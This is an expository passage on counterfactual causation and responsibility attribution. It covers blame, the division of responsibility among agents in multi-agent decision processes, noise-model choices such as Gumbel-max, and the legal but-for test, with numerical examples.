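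The alternative is to use the judge's model. For blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that the agent's own probabilities are sometimes the wrong ones to use. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor who never read a medicine's warnings may honestly believe it is safe for a patient with a heart condition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities she would have had if she had read the warnings. But if she had read every report on the 70/50 trial, she would have learned the two recovery rates and not q, so this standard does not supply a coupling either.

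Judges who agree on all the evidence can therefore disagree about the case. Suppose a doctor withheld the treatment and the patient did not recover. The probability that the treatment would have cured her is q/0.5. A judge who thinks the treatment harms nobody puts it at 40 per cent, and one who thinks the two responses are independent puts it at 70 per cent. A third, who assumes the largest possible q, is certain that the treatment would have cured her. All three would assign the doctor the same degree of blameworthiness, 0.2.

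### Dividing responsibility among several agents

When many people contribute to an outcome, each person's blame can be close to zero. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a group of fishermen overfish and the stocks collapse. Each may rightly believe that the others would have overfished anyway, so his own blameworthiness is low, while the group's is close to 1. To divide the group's blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point to an earlier measure of responsibility by Chockler and Halpern. If a vote goes 6–5, each member of the majority has responsibility 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If it goes 11–0, each voter has responsibility 1/6, because five others would have had to switch before one vote mattered.

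Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extend this to agents who act repeatedly. In these decision processes, several agents share an environment that changes by chance, and each sees only part of it. Triantafyllou and colleagues represent the environment, the observations and the agents' choices as a structural causal model with independent noise, so that they can rerun a history with one agent's action changed.

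Triantafyllou and colleagues then look for the smallest sets of actions that would have changed the outcome. Suppose an assassin can poison a victim's water at two moments, and always does so unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it the first time, does nothing the second time, and the victim dies. Saving the victim would have required changing both actions, but the researchers find it odd to call doing nothing a cause of the death. In their definition, an action counts as part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the changed history as in the actual one. The other changes are contingencies, needed only to reveal the cause's effect. Here the first poisoning is the cause.

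Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt Chockler and Halpern's measure so that an agent's responsibility is the number of its actions in the cause divided by the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency. If there are several causes, the largest of the resulting values counts. An assassin who is ready to try again gets 1/2, but he would get 1 if he were not. Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose measures that average over all the causes and leave out the agent's own contingencies, so he gets 1 either way.

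Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a card game for two teams of two, in which the team that plays the higher total in each round wins a prize card. Two agents played by fixed rules, and their opponents chose partly at random. For each deck size from four to eight cards, the researchers analysed 50 games that the agents failed to win. With six cards, the agents made 12 decisions per game. In most of these six-card games, by the researchers' own standard, the ordinary but-for definition wrongly counted at least three decisions as parts of causes, and an influential definition by Halpern and Pearl wrongly counted at least two. Correcting such errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the measure.

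All this assumes that we know how the opponents would have played in a game that never happened. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that several models fit the same game and that the choice among them can strongly affect claims about causes. They choose Gumbel-max because it satisfies counterfactual stability.

In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) speed up the search for causes and drop the assumption that the noise is known. With known noise, their program needed at most 420,000 steps to find the exact responsibilities in the card game Euchre with ten cards each, while an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion. With unknown noise, the program drew ten noise settings that fitted the observed game and averaged the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the larger of the two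 agents' errors was at most 0.25 in more than three quarters of these runs. Triantafyllou and Radanovic conclude that even unlimited computing power may not remove such errors, because the observed game may not provide enough information about the noise.

That error measures only our uncertainty about the noise, assuming the Gumbel-max model is right. Neither paper repeats its experiments with another noise model, and there seems to be no published test of how much responsibility shifts between noise models. A small example suggests that the shift could be large. Suppose a patient gets the treatment from the 70/50 trial only if two doctors both approve it. They decide at the same time, both refuse, and she does not recover. If the treatment would have cured her, the two refusals together are the cause, and each doctor's responsibility is 1/2. Otherwise, each doctor's responsibility is 0.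 The probability that the treatment would have cured her is q/0.5, so each doctor's average responsibility is q. This is 0.20 under Gumbel-max, 0.35 under independent responses, and 0.50 under the coupling that makes q largest.

A later paper, *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), studies how much of an action's effect on an outcome passes through the later decisions of other agents. Experiments cannot settle this effect if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. The paper proves that the corresponding effect for an observed history is identifiable under noise monotonicity, which means that each variable's values can be ordered so that they never fall as the noise rises. It also notes that counterfactual stability is not enough to identify the effect.

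For a variable with two values, noise monotonicity implies ordinary monotonicity, so in the example each doctor would again get 0.20. With more values, someone has to choose how to order them, and the answer depended on that choice in the earlier example with full, partial and no recovery.

### "But for" on a balance of probabilities

The but-for test comes from law, although courts seldom use models to identify causes. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that it is one of the fundamental legal definitions of causation. Under the test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In civil cases, common-law courts generally decide this on a balance of probabilities, so the claimant has to show that the harm would more likely than not have been absent without the act. For someone who was exposed to a chemical and fell ill, this means a probability of necessity above one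 half.

Suppose that ideal experiments have established how often people fall ill with and without the exposure, and that nothing else distinguishes the claimant:

| Ill if exposed | Ill if not exposed | Probability of necessity | Did the exposure probably make the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 57–100% | Yes |
| 70% | 50% | 29–71% | Open |
| 90% | 60% | 33–44% | No |

The first and last claims have the same result under every coupling, but the evidence in the middle one is compatible with both verdicts. A firm verdict against the claimant is possible only if the two rates add up to more than 100 per cent, because otherwise the upper limit is 100 per cent. For a rare illness, data of this kind can therefore prove the claimant's case but not disprove it.

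A judge could put a probability on each value of q. If she considers every value from 0.2 to 0.5 equally likely, the probability of necessity in the middle case is 50 per cent, and the claimant narrowly fails. If she gave slightly more weight to larger values of q, the claimant would succeed.

She could also rely on the burden of proof. Suppose 100 people were exposed and 70 fell ill, as the rates predict. If claimants must show that the probability of causation exceeds one half under every coupling, none of them wins, although the exposure made at least 20 of them ill. If the company must instead show that this probability is at most one half under every coupling, all 70 win, although at least 20 would have fallen ill anyway.

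A court that departed from the all-or-nothing rule could make the company pay for the 20 extra illnesses and divide the money among the 70. The figure of 20 does not depend on q, but it equals the number of illnesses the company caused only if the exposure prevented none. If q is 0.5, the exposure made 50 people ill and protected 30 others.
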